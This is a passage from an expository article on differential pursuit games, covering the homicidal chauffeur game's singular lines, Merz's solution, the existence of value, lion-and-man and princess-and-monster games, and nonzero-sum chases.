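Now suppose the same car has a capture radius of 2 m, so that β = 0.2 and the barriers are open. The pedestrian runs at 5 m/s and the car drives at 10 m/s, so one unit of time is one second.

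Suppose the pedestrian stands 10 m directly to the right of the car. If the driver turns hard right, the car circles him and he can stand still. If he is anywhere within 5 m of the centre of the turn, he can keep his position relative to the car by running around the centre at the car's angular rate. Robertson calls the areas around the two turning centres safety zones.

The barrier starts at the edge of the usable part, runs forward past the nose of the car, bends out to the right and back, and ends about 36 m away, behind the car and to its right. Level with the car, it lies about 34 m out. A pedestrian on the inner side can keep the car from bringing him across the barrier, so the car can get him in front only by bringing him around the barrier's far end. The driver therefore turns left, away from him, gains distance, and then comes back to charge.

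Even when capture is certain, the capture time jumps at the barrier. The gap between the two barriers is narrowest 5 m ahead of the car, where it is about 1.4 m wide. A pedestrian 2.3 m ahead of the car and 1.1 m to its right is on the right-hand barrier. If he starts slightly further left, the car hits him in about 0.2 seconds, but if he starts slightly further right, he can sidestep, and the driver needs more than 10 seconds to catch him. The jump shrinks along the barrier and disappears at its far end.

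### The lines Isaacs found

Besides the barrier, Isaacs found several other lines where the best play changes or is not unique. These are the game's singular surfaces, which are curves in a plane. Merz preferred the name "exceptional lines".

The line straight ahead of the car is a **universal line**. Optimal paths join it from both sides and then follow it. On the line, the car drives straight and the pedestrian runs straight away from it, as in the chase with simple motion. If the pedestrian starts beyond the barrier, the car first turns towards him as sharply as it can. According to Mahapatra and colleagues, it stops turning when it points at the spot where he started. From the outset, he runs along the line that the car will follow after its turn, so his speed doesn't affect the turn. If he starts 40 m directly to the right of the example car, the turn takes 1.9 seconds and the straight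 chase takes 7.2 seconds, for a total of 9.1 seconds.

When the pedestrian is directly behind the car, the solution depends on his distance from it. If he is far back, he is on a **dispersal line**, from which optimal paths leave on both sides. The driver can turn hard left or hard right with the same result, and the pedestrian must see which way the car turns before choosing his own direction.

Closer in, the line behind the car is again a universal line. The driver goes straight ahead to gain room, and the pedestrian runs after the car, which Merz calls a "reverse chase". By following, the pedestrian delays the moment when the car has enough distance to turn round usefully. For the example car, the play changes from one kind to the other at about 28 m, according to Merz's equations. A pedestrian who starts 10 m directly behind the car lasts about 16.4 seconds, whereas one who starts 40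 m behind lasts only 14.9.

An **equivocal line** runs from the 28 m point to the far end of the barrier. When the state reaches it, the pedestrian is running straight towards the car and has two equally good options. He can break off and flee along a tangent to the car's turning circle, in which case the driver turns towards him at the full rate. He can also keep running at the car, which keeps the state on the line, and the driver's best reply is then to turn at an intermediate rate. In the example, this is half the full rate where the line leaves the axis, and it stays between 0.50 and 0.55 of the full rate along the whole line.

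The intermediate rate seems to require the driver to know what the pedestrian is doing at that instant. Merz explains it as the limit of very fast switching. On one side of the line the driver should turn fully left, and on the other fully right. If the pedestrian holds the state on the line, the driver switches back and forth, and the share of time spent turning each way sets the average rate. Turning right three quarters of the time, for instance, averages to half the full rate to the right. At the end of the line, a pedestrian who reached the end of the barrier exactly could follow the barrier and avoid capture on that pass. To prevent this, Merz, following Isaacs, has the driver delay the switch by an infinitesimal time, so that the state passes just beyond the barrier's end.

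### Merz's solution

Isaacs' treatment was complete only for fairly narrow ranges of the two parameters. Breakwell and Merz at first believed little remained to learn about the game, and turned to a harder one in which both players drive cars. Difficulties there made them doubt they understood the simpler game, and Merz went back to solve it for all parameter values. They presented preliminary results at a conference in 1969, and Merz corrected some details in his thesis.

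Merz used Isaacs' method of filling the plane with backward paths. Where the paths left gaps or the computed play was not optimal, he looked for a further line. He found that the pedestrian sometimes does best by running along the edge of the capture circle, touching it without entering, a tactic Merz calls safe contact. He also found dispersal lines on which the pedestrian has the choice, and two kinds of line that appeared to be new to the theory. Bernhard credits Breakwell with one, the envelope, and Merz with the other, the focal line.

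The **switch envelope** occurs when the barriers are only just open. When the pedestrian is close to the barrier on its inner side, the driver normally turns away at once. In part of this area, however, the driver does better to turn towards him first. This threatens an immediate hit and forces the pedestrian to run at right angles to the barrier, a poor direction for the longer chase that follows. The paths of this first turn run tangentially into a curve, the switch envelope. There the driver may keep turning towards the pedestrian, who then runs along a gentle curve on the ground while the state stays on the envelope. When the driver turns away, the state leaves the envelope and the pedestrian has to change direction abruptly. The driver makes this choice, whereas on the equivocal line the pedestrian does.

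On a **focal line**, the driver may turn fully left or fully right, and the pedestrian has a reply to each that produces the same relative motion. The driver can switch between the two as often as he likes, provided the pedestrian responds immediately. The car then follows a chain of short arcs, and the pedestrian's track is a sawtooth. An intermediate rate of turn would move the state along the line more slowly. At a distance r from the car, a switch from full left to full right changes the pedestrian's relative velocity by 2r. The pedestrian must cancel this change, but reversing direction changes his velocity by at most 2s, so a focal line can exist only within a distance s of the car.

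Each kind of line appears only for certain values of s and β. Merz divided the parameter plane into five regions with 20 subregions, each with its own combination of lines, and noted small variations within some of them. He counted more than 20 qualitatively different forms of solution. When the capture radius is large compared with R, the car makes at most one sharp turn and then chases in a straight line, while the pedestrian runs straight throughout. But in a tiny strip of parameter values, an optimal chase can have 15 stages. One such chase includes a lunge, a turn away, a stretch on the focal line, two episodes of safe contact, a reverse chase and an equivocal line before the car closes in.

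The thesis describes the solution as complete for all values of the parameters, but Merz acknowledged that "there is no proof" that the set of boundaries between subregions is complete. He had located many of these boundaries by numerical search and had seen the solution deform smoothly whenever he changed the parameters, so he thought it unlikely that he had missed a form of the solution. Still, the surprises he met along the way discouraged him from presuming that the set was complete.

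Merz's caution seems reasonable given the difficulty others had with the game. Christian Marchal's *Analytical Study of a Case of the Homicidal Chauffeur Game Problem* describes the earlier results as surprisingly complicated. Marchal used an extension of Pontryagin's theory to two players, but left the study unfinished because its last part was too involved. *Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Patsko and Turova, 2011) reviews the game's history and modern work on it. According to *Operator-Theoretic Methods for Differential Games* (2025), there still appears to be no general way to automate solving games with singularities.

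In *The Classical Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, Pachter and Coates (2019) work through the whole solution process for Isaacs' range of parameters. They note that authors often mention the game although its full solution is not readily available, and they try to dispel some popular misconceptions. The paper covers only this classical part of the parameter plane, so it does not settle whether Merz's list of forms is complete. In a related thesis, *An Investigation of the Homicidal Chauffeur Differential Game*, Coates builds up to the solution through two one-player control problems and a simpler game from Isaacs.

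Mahapatra and colleagues recently studied a pedestrian who hides his top speed from the driver by starting slowly and speeding up later. They prove that this gains him nothing from certain starting positions, including some from which the car turns once and then drives straight. The car makes the same turn whatever his speed, so running slowly only loses him distance. The paper also gives numerical evidence that the deception delays capture from some other positions.

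### Two cars

If the pedestrian also drives a car, the chase becomes the game of two cars, which Isaacs also posed. The evader's heading now matters because he cannot change it instantly. The state therefore has three coordinates, two for the relative position and one for the angle between the headings, and the lines in the homicidal chauffeur game become surfaces in three dimensions.

Merz, in *The Game of Two Identical Cars*, solved the case where both cars have the same speed and minimum turning radius. He first found the barrier, which bounds the states from which the pursuer can force capture, and then the best steering inside it. The solution includes a universal surface for the pursuer and a dispersal surface for the evader. For cars that differ, Breakwell and Merz calculated in 1977 the smallest capture radius that allows capture from every start. Exarchos and colleagues cite a general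 result that a pursuer can guarantee capture from every start only if it is faster and has no major disadvantage in manoeuvrability. The homicidal chauffeur under point capture fails the second requirement because the pedestrian can turn on the spot.

Exarchos and colleagues study the reverse of Isaacs' game, in which an agile pursuer chases a car that is at least as fast. This game also needs only two coordinates, and they derive an explicit formula for the barrier. The evading driver's best strategy does not depend on the speeds or the capture radius, which makes the game far simpler than the homicidal chauffeur. They suggest using the barrier to prevent collisions between ships or aircraft, because a captain who knows it knows how close another vessel can come before it could force a collision if it tried. The barrier is harder to use when both vessels have limited turning, because the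 captain would also need to know how tightly the other can turn and to measure its heading continuously. The heading adds a third coordinate, which also makes the game harder to compute, since Bernhard puts the practical limit for solving Isaacs' equation at three or four state dimensions.

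## Does every pursuit game have a value?

The value of a game is the payoff that each side can guarantee by playing its best strategy. Bernhard points out that this means nothing until someone specifies which strategies are allowed. Under the definitions mathematicians now use, an ordinary chase in which each side can see the other has a value, but they settled this only more than thirty years after Isaacs' first report. The result does not cover some games.

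### Feedback rules that produce no motion

Suppose a body moves along a line at speed 1, and its rule is to go left when its position is zero or more and right when its position is negative. If it starts at zero, it cannot go left, because the rule would immediately send it back. The rule doesn't let it go right or stop either, so no motion from zero obeys the rule. If we reverse the directions, so that the body moves away from zero, two motions from zero obey the rule at every later moment, one to the left and one to the right.

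Both difficulties occur in the homicidal chauffeur game. Optimal paths leave the dispersal line in two directions. On the equivocal line, the driver's best rate of turn depends on what the pedestrian is doing at that instant, which a feedback rule does not take into account. Allowing only continuous rules would guarantee that a motion exists, but would exclude the best strategies in many games.

### Three repairs

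Wendell Fleming and Avner Friedman replaced continuous play with a series of short time steps. Both sides see the state at the start of each step, and one side commits to its control for that step before the other chooses. The control can be constant during the step or follow a course fixed when the step begins. The stepwise game has a value for each order of choosing. If the two values approach the same limit as the steps shrink, that limit is the value of the continuous game.

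Nikolai Krasovskii and Andrei Subbotin kept feedback rules, even discontinuous ones, and called them positional strategies. A side checks the state at certain instants and holds the control its rule prescribes until the next check. The motions the rule produces are defined as the limits of these stepwise motions as the time between checks shrinks to zero. The body on the line then moves back and forth around zero in ever smaller steps, and in the limit it stays there. *Viscosity solutions and programmed iteration method for Isaacs equation* describes how Krasovskii and Subbotin characterised the value as a function that satisfies certain stability conditions. Roughly, these require that from any state, each side can keep the function from changing to its disadvantage.

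Emilio Roxin, Pravin Varaiya, Robert Elliott and Nigel Kalton developed the third repair, the **nonanticipative strategy**. It is a rule φ that turns the opponent's control v, as a function of time, into one's own control φ[v]. If two controls of the opponent agree up to time t, the replies must also agree up to time t, so the rule can use the opponent's past and present control but not its future control. Constant bearing navigation, in which the pursuer matches the evader's current sideways motion, is nonanticipative but is not a feedback strategy.

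The third approach only plays a rule against a control, which avoids having to define the outcome when two discontinuous rules are played against each other. This restriction often makes no difference, since Bernhard cites a lemma by Berkovitz that an opponent facing a given feedback rule can do as well with a control fixed in advance as with any feedback rule of its own.

### Upper value, lower value and the Isaacs condition

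Nonanticipative strategies give an advantage to whichever side uses them, because that side sees the other's current control before choosing its own. The **lower value** gives this advantage to the pursuer, who minimises, and the **upper value** gives it to the evader:

V⁻ = inf_φ sup_v J(φ[v], v),  V⁺ = sup_ψ inf_u J(u, ψ[u]).

In the earlier definition of value, inf sup was the larger expression, but here it is the smaller. This is because the evader's supremum now runs only over controls, while the pursuer follows a rule that depends on the evader's control as it unfolds.

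The game has a value if V⁻ = V⁺. Bardi (2023), in *Notes of the course "Differential Equations"*, remarks that any more realistic notion of value lies between the two. If they are equal, seeing the opponent's control gives no advantage, and all reasonable definitions of value agree.

Whether they are equal usually depends on the **Isaacs condition**. Let L be the rate at which the payoff accumulates, which is 1 when the payoff is time, and let H = L + p·f(x, u, v). The condition is that

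min_u max_v H = max_v min_u H

for every state x and every vector p that could be a gradient of the value.

An ordinary chase meets this condition because, as the derivation of the Isaacs equation showed, its Hamiltonian H is the sum of a part without v and a part without u. This is also true for payoffs other than time if L splits the same way. The condition therefore holds for the homicidal chauffeur, for two cars and for any number of aircraft that each steer themselves.

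### A game without a value

The condition can fail when both controls act on the same motion. Suppose a number x changes according to ẋ = uv, where u and v can each be 1 or −1. The payoff is x at a fixed time T. The first side chooses u to make it small, and the second chooses v to make it large. If p = 1, then min_u max_v uv = 1, because the second side can match u, but max_v min_u uv = −1, because the first side can choose the opposite of v.

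If the game starts at x₀, the lower value is x₀ − T and the upper value is x₀ + T. Shorter time steps do not close this gap. With steps of length h, the player who chooses second gains 2h per step, and there are T/h steps, so the total gain is always 2T. In a chase with a smooth value function, the gain per step is only of order h², so the total shrinks to zero with h.

At each instant, this game is heads or tails, and the remedy is the same. If the first side tosses a fair coin to choose u at the start of each step, and the other side cannot see the result until the step is over, the average change in x is zero whatever v is. The second side can do the same. The final x then averages x₀, with a standard deviation of √(hT). For T = 1 and h = 0.0001 this is 0.01, so with very short steps the final x is nearly certain to be close to x₀.

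Bardi works through an equivalent example due to Berkovitz, ẏ = (a − b)², where a and b are each 0 or 1. If y starts at y₀, the game lasts for time T, and the payoff is y at the end, then the lower value is y₀, the upper value is y₀ + T, and the value with random play is halfway between them.

*Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix, 2012) proves that a large class of fixed-duration games have a value when both sides play randomly. The paper divides time into steps and requires that, given the past, each side's random control for the next step is independent of the other's. As the steps shrink, the lower and upper values converge to the same limit. The proof replaces each control with a probability distribution over controls, so the minimum and maximum can always be swapped. Krasovskii and Subbotin had already obtained values without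 the Isaacs condition by using positional strategies. *Value in mixed strategies for zero-sum stochastic differential games without Isaacs condition* (2014) extends the random-play result to games with noise in the motion.

The example ẋ = uv also shows a flaw in nonanticipative strategies. Suppose the first side uses the rule "u is the opposite of v" and the second uses "v is the same as u". Both rules are allowed, but no pair of controls satisfies both, so they cannot be played against each other. Buckdahn and colleagues avoid this by adding a short delay. On the first step neither rule can depend on the opponent's control, so both controls are determined. These determine the controls on the second step, and so on.

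### Solving the Isaacs equation at a kink

Even when both sides' strategies are well defined, the value may have kinks, where it has no gradient and so cannot satisfy the Isaacs equation in the ordinary sense. Lions and Souganidis (1984) note in *Differential Games, Optimal Control and Directional Derivatives of Viscosity Solutions* that value functions are usually not smooth enough for the equation to make sense.

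Suppose a swimmer with speed 1 is in a channel between x = −1 and x = 1. The shortest time to reach a bank is V = 1 − |x|, which satisfies |V′| = 1 except at its kink in the middle. A zigzag function that is zero at both banks and in the middle, with peaks at x = ±½, also satisfies this equation except at its kinks, but it wrongly gives a time of zero from the middle.

Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions defined the **viscosity solution**, which excludes such false solutions. At a kink, they test the equation on smooth functions that touch V there and otherwise stay on one side of it. In this example, the slope at the kink must be at most 1 in size for functions touching from above and at least 1 in size for functions touching from below. At the peak of 1 − |x|, every smooth function touching from above has a slope between −1 and 1, so the peak passes. The zigzag fails because a horizontal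 line, with slope 0, touches its middle valley from below.

For a pursuit game, the test follows from Isaacs' tenet of transition. Suppose w is smooth, equals V at the state x and is at least V nearby. Over a short time h,

w(x) = V(x) ≈ min_u max_v [h + V(x + hf)] ≤ min_u max_v [h + w(x + hf)].

Subtracting w(x), dividing by h and letting h go to zero gives min_u max_v [1 + ∇w·f] ≥ 0. If w touches V from below, the inequality reverses. Where V is smooth, it can serve as its own test function from both sides, so the two inequalities together give the Isaacs equation.

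In 1984, Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis applied this idea to the values defined with nonanticipative strategies. Their theorem covers games of fixed duration in which the controls come from closed, bounded sets and the motion and payoff are bounded and change gradually with the state. In Bardi's version, the upper value is the only bounded, continuous viscosity solution of the Isaacs equation with min max, and the lower value is the only such solution of the equation with max min. Under the Isaacs condition, the two equations are the same, so the two values are equal. Bernhard adds that all the other values then coincide too. Until then, it was an open question whether the different repairs led to the same value. In *Approximation Schemes for Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (1983), Souganidis had already used viscosity solutions to show that stepwise approximations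 converge, which also implies that the value exists.

Many chases do not meet the theorem's assumptions. The time until capture may be infinite, and in the homicidal chauffeur game the capture time jumps at the barrier. *The concept of value in differential games of survival* (1993) covers games that end when the state reaches a target, including those in which it may never do so. Under suitable assumptions, the upper and lower values from Fleming's and Friedman's schemes still converge. The value also jumps in the game where an evader escapes from two sensing disks, and Rubio and Ruiz proved directly that both orders of information give the same value there.

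Walls cause a different problem, as Buckdahn, Cardaliaguet and Quincampoix explain in *Some Recent Aspects of Differential Game Theory* (2010). A body at a wall cannot use every control, and two bodies that start close together may not be able to follow nearby courses. The value may then change abruptly, and the usual uniqueness argument can fail. Isaacs had already studied such games, but the existence of a value in a general setting was proved only a few years before the survey. The proof requires that each side be responsible only for keeping its own bodies within bounds.

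### Every start is either capturable or safe

The question of value takes a simpler form in the game of kind. A starting state is capturable if the pursuer has one strategy that forces capture against every evasion, and safe if the evader has one strategy that escapes every pursuit. The theorems of the alternative mentioned in connection with the barrier state that, for a given class of games, every starting state is either capturable or safe.

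If the pursuer cannot guarantee capture from a starting position, some evasion defeats each pursuer strategy, but different strategies might need different evasions. A theorem of the alternative establishes the stronger result that a single evader strategy defeats every pursuer strategy. Bernhard writes that Krasovskii, Pierre Cardaliaguet and others have proved such theorems for essentially all pursuit games of interest, under the Isaacs condition.

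A result about the game of kind can also help with the game of degree. Whether the pursuer can force capture by time t is a question of kind, and the value is the t at which the answer changes from no to yes. Bernhard warns that this conversion needs care.

These theorems depend on how the definitions limit each side's reactions. A 1987 grant from the US National Science Foundation was to study games in which both sides could choose their actions as play evolved. According to the grant's summary on Grantome, earlier Soviet and other work on capture and evasion let only one side do so.

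### Can both the lion and the man win?

In a problem posed by Richard Rado, a lion and a man with the same top speed run around a closed disc, and the lion wins if it reaches the man's exact position. In 1952, Abram Besicovitch found a strategy that lets the man survive forever. In *Lion and Man* (2009), Bollobás, Leader and Walters asked whether the lion could have a winning strategy too.

A strategy in their paper is a nonanticipative rule that gives a player's path in response to each path the opponent might take, and it wins if it succeeds against all of them. *Best Laid Plans of Lions and Men* (2017), which uses the same definitions, points out that this is a strong requirement, since a man with a winning strategy survives even if he tells the lion the whole strategy before the start and the lion chooses its path accordingly. But the definition doesn't require that the two players' strategies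 can be played against each other, so a winning strategy for one side does not by itself rule out one for the other.

Bollobás and colleagues found spaces where both sides have winning strategies. One is a solid cylinder with radius and height 1. The man starts at the centre of the floor and the lion directly above him on the ceiling. Distance is the larger of the horizontal distance and the difference in height, so a player can move at full speed horizontally and vertically at once. The lion wins by copying the man's horizontal movements exactly while descending at full speed, and catches him within 1 unit of time.

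To win, the man first gets out from under the lion. If the lion starts by running due east at full speed, even for the briefest moment, the man runs west at full speed for half a unit of time. Otherwise he runs east. This is allowed because at any time after the start he needs to know only how the lion moved during an arbitrarily short initial period. In the first case, the lion cannot stay above the man because it starts east while he runs west. In the second, it falls behind at once because he runs due east at full speed and it does not. Once he is out from under the lion, the man uses Besicovitch's strategy horizontally and survives forever.

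If the lion's rule is to copy the man, and the man's rule is to run east unless the lion does, no pair of paths obeys both rules, just as no u and v satisfy both "opposite of v" and "same as u". In a square with distance measured this way, both sides have winning strategies from any two distinct starting points.

The man escapes only if he reacts instantly. Bollobás and colleagues consider a version in which lion and man take turns to run for a time ε. In any arena where the lion has a winning strategy in continuous time, it can then get within a distance ε of the man, so a lion with a positive capture radius wins if the turns are short enough. A theorem of the alternative that covers such arenas must therefore rule out this kind of escape, for instance by requiring the man to stay at least a fixed positive distance from the lion.

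In the original disc, the lion cannot also have a winning strategy. Besicovitch's strategy commits the man to a series of straight runs, each for a definite time. Whatever rule the lion follows, the chase can therefore be worked out one run at a time, and the man survives. The same argument applies whenever one side has a winning strategy that commits it for some positive time at every stage. Bollobás and colleagues expect that the two sides cannot both have winning strategies in any region of ordinary Euclidean space if the chase has a time limit, but they left the question open.

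### Can neither side win?

Bollobás and colleagues prove that at least one side has a winning strategy in a chase with a time limit in a compact space, such as a closed disc. They also give an example of a game with two pursuers in a non-compact space where neither side has a winning strategy.

The example starts from a race to the centre of a circle. Two runners with equal speed start at opposite points, each on its own arc, and can leave the arc only along spokes that lead to the centre. If one runner is at a spoke when the other is not, it can run in and win. To be sure of at least a draw, a runner must be at a spoke whenever the other is. The spokes are arranged so that neither runner can do this by moving continuously, so every strategy for one runner loses to some path of the other.

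Now let one runner be the man and the other a lion, add a second lion that starts too far back to stop the man from reaching the centre, and attach an endless road to the centre. If the man gets to the centre first, he escapes along the road. Whatever strategy the lions use, some path takes him there first, so the lions have no winning strategy. But whatever strategy the man uses, the first lion has a path that stops him from reaching the road. That lion can then wait at the centre while the second lion chases him round the circle and traps him on a spoke. So the man has no winning strategy either.

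Bollobás and colleagues place the spokes using the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. They did not know whether an explicit example exists.

### Chasing in the dark

All these games assume that both sides see the state. In his 1965 book, Isaacs posed the **princess and monster game**, in which a monster searches for a princess in a completely dark room. Both know the shape of the room, and the monster catches her when it comes within a small capture radius. *A Review of Minimum Cost* (2025) traces the field of search games back to this book, which also contains a simpler game in which the hider stays still.

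In the simplest case, the room is the interval from −1 to 1, the princess and the monster both move at speed 1, and each chooses where to start. The monster can guarantee capture within 2 units of time by sweeping from one end to the other. It can't guarantee a shorter time, because a princess who knew its path could always last at least 2. The princess can't guarantee any time at all, because a monster who knew her path could start where she does and catch her immediately. With pure strategies, which involve no chance, the best guarantees are therefore 2 for the monster and 0 for the princess, so there is no saddle point.

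A monster that chooses its starting end at random and then sweeps across lowers its guaranteed average capture time to 1.5. A sweep from either end reaches the centre at time 1. A sweep from the side the princess is on at that moment would already have caught her, and a sweep from the other side would catch her by time 2. She can achieve 1.5 against this strategy by waiting at the centre until just before time 1 and then running to one end.

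Researchers apparently assumed that this was the solution and that the interval was too trivial to study. *The "Princess and Monster" game on an interval* shows that the monster can do better and that the value lies between 15/11, about 1.36, and 13/9, about 1.44. Every network has a finite value when both sides may play at random, but only the circle had been solved. In the circle's solution, each player starts at a random point, then repeatedly tosses a coin to choose a direction and runs halfway round. On average, they meet after three quarters of the time a full lap takes.

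Shmuel Gal solved the princess and monster game for rooms in the late 1970s. The princess goes to a random place, stays there for a while, then goes to another random place, and so on. If she stays too long, a systematic search is likely to find her, and if she moves too often, she is more likely to run into the monster. The monster divides the room into many narrow rectangles, searches one chosen at random, and then picks another.

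A monster with speed w and capture radius r covers new ground at a rate of at most 2rw, so in a room of area A the average time to capture is about A/(2rw). For a 100 m by 100 m room, a speed of 1 m/s and a capture radius of 1 m, this is about 5,000 seconds. If the princess never moved, a systematic sweep would find her in about half that time on average.

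## Why do most results concern two sides with opposite aims?

The chases that Isaacs, Breakwell and Merz studied have two sides, and whatever one side gains the other loses. Real agents often do not fit this description. Two pursuers may each want to make the capture themselves, an evader may care about saving fuel as well as escaping, and two fighter aircraft may each be hunting the other. Most exact results still concern two opposed sides, mainly because opposed aims give the game a single value function, make all saddle points equally good, and let each side guarantee its result against any opponent. All of these properties can fail when the aims are not opposed.

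### Equal and interchangeable saddle points

Suppose a two-sided game has two saddle points, (φ₁, ψ₁) and (φ₂, ψ₂), where the pursuer chooses φ to make J small and the evader chooses ψ to make it large. Then

J(φ₁, ψ₁) ≤ J(φ₂, ψ₁) ≤ J(φ₂, ψ₂) ≤ J(φ₁, ψ₂) ≤ J(φ₁, ψ₁).

Each step in the chain compares the payoff at a saddle point with the payoff when one side leaves it, and leaving cannot help that side. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the payoffs in it are equal. Therefore (φ₁, ψ₂) and (φ₂, ψ₁) are also saddle points. Game theorists call this property **interchangeability**. It lets a pursuer use any of its saddle-point strategies without knowing which one the evader has chosen.

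Starr and Ho (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, use an example to show what happens when two players' aims are not directly opposed. Two people choose between a football game and a concert. Player 1 prefers football and player 2 prefers the concert, but both would rather go together than apart. The entries are costs, with player 1's first, and each player wants to keep their own cost low.

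| | Player 2: football | Player 2: concert |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: football | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1: concert | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |

Both players going to the football game is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to the concert. The two equilibria have different losses and are not interchangeable. If each player follows the equilibrium it prefers, they end up apart and each loses 2. Announcing a plan can also help a player, because once player 1 has committed to football, player 2 does best to follow. When two players have opposite aims, neither gains by disclosing its strategy.

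An equilibrium strategy guarantees little here, because player 1's cost can be 2 whichever event it chooses. If it picks football with probability one third, its average cost is at most 4/3, which is still higher than its cost in either equilibrium.

Bressan, in *Noncooperative Differential Games*, describes one way to settle such a dispute. It splits any two-player game into two parts, one where both players share the average of their costs and a zero-sum one over half the difference between them. In the example, going together has an average cost of 0.5, and the zero-sum part has value 0. Each player should therefore end up with a cost of 0.5, so whoever gets the preferred event pays the other 0.5. The method needs a form of payment that both players trust, which opponents in a chase rarely have.

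### A chase in which both sides pay for fuel

Starr and Ho apply the same comparison to an interceptor and its target. In the simplest version, the two move along a line for a fixed time T. They have no speed limit, but they pay for speed. If the pursuer runs towards the evader at speed u, the evader runs away at speed v, and r is the distance between them, the pursuer minimises

½ r(T)² + ½ ∫ u² dt,

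and the evader minimises

−½ r(T)² + ½ ∫ v² dt.

The pursuer wants the final distance to be small and the evader wants it to be large, but the game is not zero-sum, because each side's cost includes only its own fuel. An earlier version by Ho, Bryson and Baron was zero-sum because it also subtracted the opponent's fuel from each side's cost, so each side benefited when the other burned more. Starr and Ho think leaving that term out may be more plausible in some applications.

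With the term included, the solution is simple. Both run at a speed equal to the current distance, so the distance never changes. Without it, the equilibrium speeds are u = pr and v = qr, where p and q depend on the time left, τ:

dp/dτ = p(2q − p),  dq/dτ = q(q − 2p),  p(0) = q(0) = 1.

The table gives the costs when the chase lasts half a unit of time, as multiples of ½r₀², where r₀ is the starting distance. Both reduced multiples in the fourth row and the evader's 120% are Starr and Ho's.

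| How they play | Pursuer's cost | Evader's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, both reacting to the distance | 1.16 | −0.46 |
| Pursuer keeps to equilibrium, evader runs 20% faster than its equilibrium rule | 1.29 | −0.45 |
| Equilibrium, both fixing their course in advance | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Pursuer at 80% and evader at 71% of its equilibrium rule | 1.00 | −0.57 |
| Pursuer at 80% and evader at 120% | 1.34 | −0.60 |

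In the second row, the evader makes a mistake and loses only 0.01, but the pursuer loses 0.13 despite playing its equilibrium strategy throughout. In a zero-sum game, the same mistake could only have helped the pursuer.

Both sides do better in the fourth row than at the equilibrium because they burn less fuel. But the evader can then gain another 0.03 by speeding up, which raises the pursuer's cost from 1.00 to 1.34. This is the prisoners' dilemma, in which two players who each act in their own interest both do worse than if they had cooperated. Starr and Ho point out that many agreements would be better for both players than the equilibrium, and that the mathematics does not determine which one to choose.

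A cautious player could ignore the opponent's motives and prepare for the worst. The evader's safest plan is to stay where it is, at a cost of 0, because any fuel it burns is wasted if the pursuer reaches it anyway. The pursuer has no safe plan, because an evader that ignores its fuel use can get arbitrarily far away. Starr and Ho call such worst-case planning "excessively pessimistic" when aims are not opposed.

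### Fixed courses and reactions

The first and third rows of the table differ only in what the players can observe. If both must fix their course at the start, each runs at the constant speed r₀ and the distance does not change. If both react to the current distance, the distance shrinks by about a fifth. A reacting pursuer speeds up when the evader pulls away, so the evader gains less from running and runs more slowly. In the zero-sum version, fixed courses and reactions produce the same motion and payoff.

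When both sides fix their courses, the distance stays at r₀, so the pursuer moves the same way whether its rule is "run at speed r₀" or "run at a speed equal to the current distance". But the evader's best reply depends on the rule. Against the first, it does best to run at speed r₀, while against the second it does best to start at about 0.54r₀ and speed up to about 0.89r₀. The pursuer's course is therefore part of an equilibrium under the first rule but not the second.

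When players can also remember the past, many rules fit the same course, and each can change what the opponent does best. Bernhard cites a 1977 paper by Tamer Başar on the resulting equilibria, described in its title as "informationally nonunique". Bressan gives an example in which each player learns, after a short delay, what the other did. The players can then agree to cooperate and threaten to punish anyone who cheats. In the fuel game, such a threat might support the outcome in the fourth row of the table. Bressan warns that a threat works only if it is credible, since punishing may also hurt the punisher.

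### Two equations that depend on each other

In a game with opposed aims, the pursuer's value function is the evader's with the sign reversed, so one Isaacs equation is enough. Otherwise each player needs its own. In the fuel game, call the two functions V and W, for the pursuer's and the evader's costs, and write V′ and W′ for their rates of change with distance. The best speeds are u = V′ and v = −W′, and the equations are

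∂V/∂τ = −½(V′)² − V′W′,
∂W/∂τ = −½(W′)² − V′W′.

Neither equation can be solved alone, because each contains the other's unknown function. Starr and Ho observe that one must also solve a small nonzero-sum game between the players' controls at every instant, and that this game may have several equilibria or none.

The system can also be unstable. A problem is **well-posed** if it has exactly one solution and small changes in the data cause only small changes in that solution. Bressan tests this by adding a small ripple to the value functions. In a well-posed problem the ripple travels, but in an ill-posed one it grows exponentially, and faster at shorter wavelengths.

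For games in which the players' controls act separately, the test uses two vectors: a describes how a change in player 2's control affects player 1's value, and b describes the reverse. The ripples travel only if (a·ξ)(b·ξ) ≥ 0 for every direction ξ in the state space. With two or more state coordinates, a and b usually point in different directions, and then some ξ makes the product negative, so the problem is ill-posed in general. In a zero-sum game both vectors are zero, because each player's control already maximizes or minimizes the single payoff and a small change to it has no first-order effect.

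The fuel game fails the test even though it has only one state coordinate. The product V′W′ equals −pqr², which is negative because one player wants the distance shorter and the other wants it longer. Where the product is −1, a ripple with a wavelength of 0.1 grows more than 500-fold in a tenth of a unit of time, and one with a wavelength of 0.01 grows by a factor of about 10²⁷. A tiny error in the final costs can therefore change the computed strategies completely.

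Starr and Ho still get an answer because they consider only value functions proportional to r², which rules out ripples. This works whenever the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic. According to Bressan, a large part of the literature on feedback Nash equilibria deals with such linear-quadratic games. However, *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* (Bressan and Nguyen, 2016) shows that a linear-quadratic game with one state coordinate and no time limit can have either one or infinitely many feedback equilibria.

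### When several pursuers count as one side

Pursuers that share one payoff and their information count as one side, so in principle the two-sided theory covers any number of them. However, each extra pursuer adds coordinates to the state and makes the Isaacs equation harder to solve.

Even when pursuers share a payoff, the game may have no value if they cannot share information. Suppose an evader hides behind one of two doors, and two pursuers catch it only if both open that door. If they can toss a coin together in secret, they can both open the same randomly chosen door and succeed half the time. If they cannot communicate, each has to toss its own coin, and they can guarantee success only a quarter of the time. The evader still cannot hold them below one half, because both can open whichever door it is more likely to choose. This gap between a quarter and a half means that the game without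 communication has no value.

It is also not enough for the payoffs to add up to zero, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. Li, Meng and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* that a Nash equilibrium can be computed efficiently in two-player zero-sum games. With three players, or with two players whose interests are not opposed, even approximating one is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class for which no one knows an efficient method.

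### Selfish evaders and selfish pursuers

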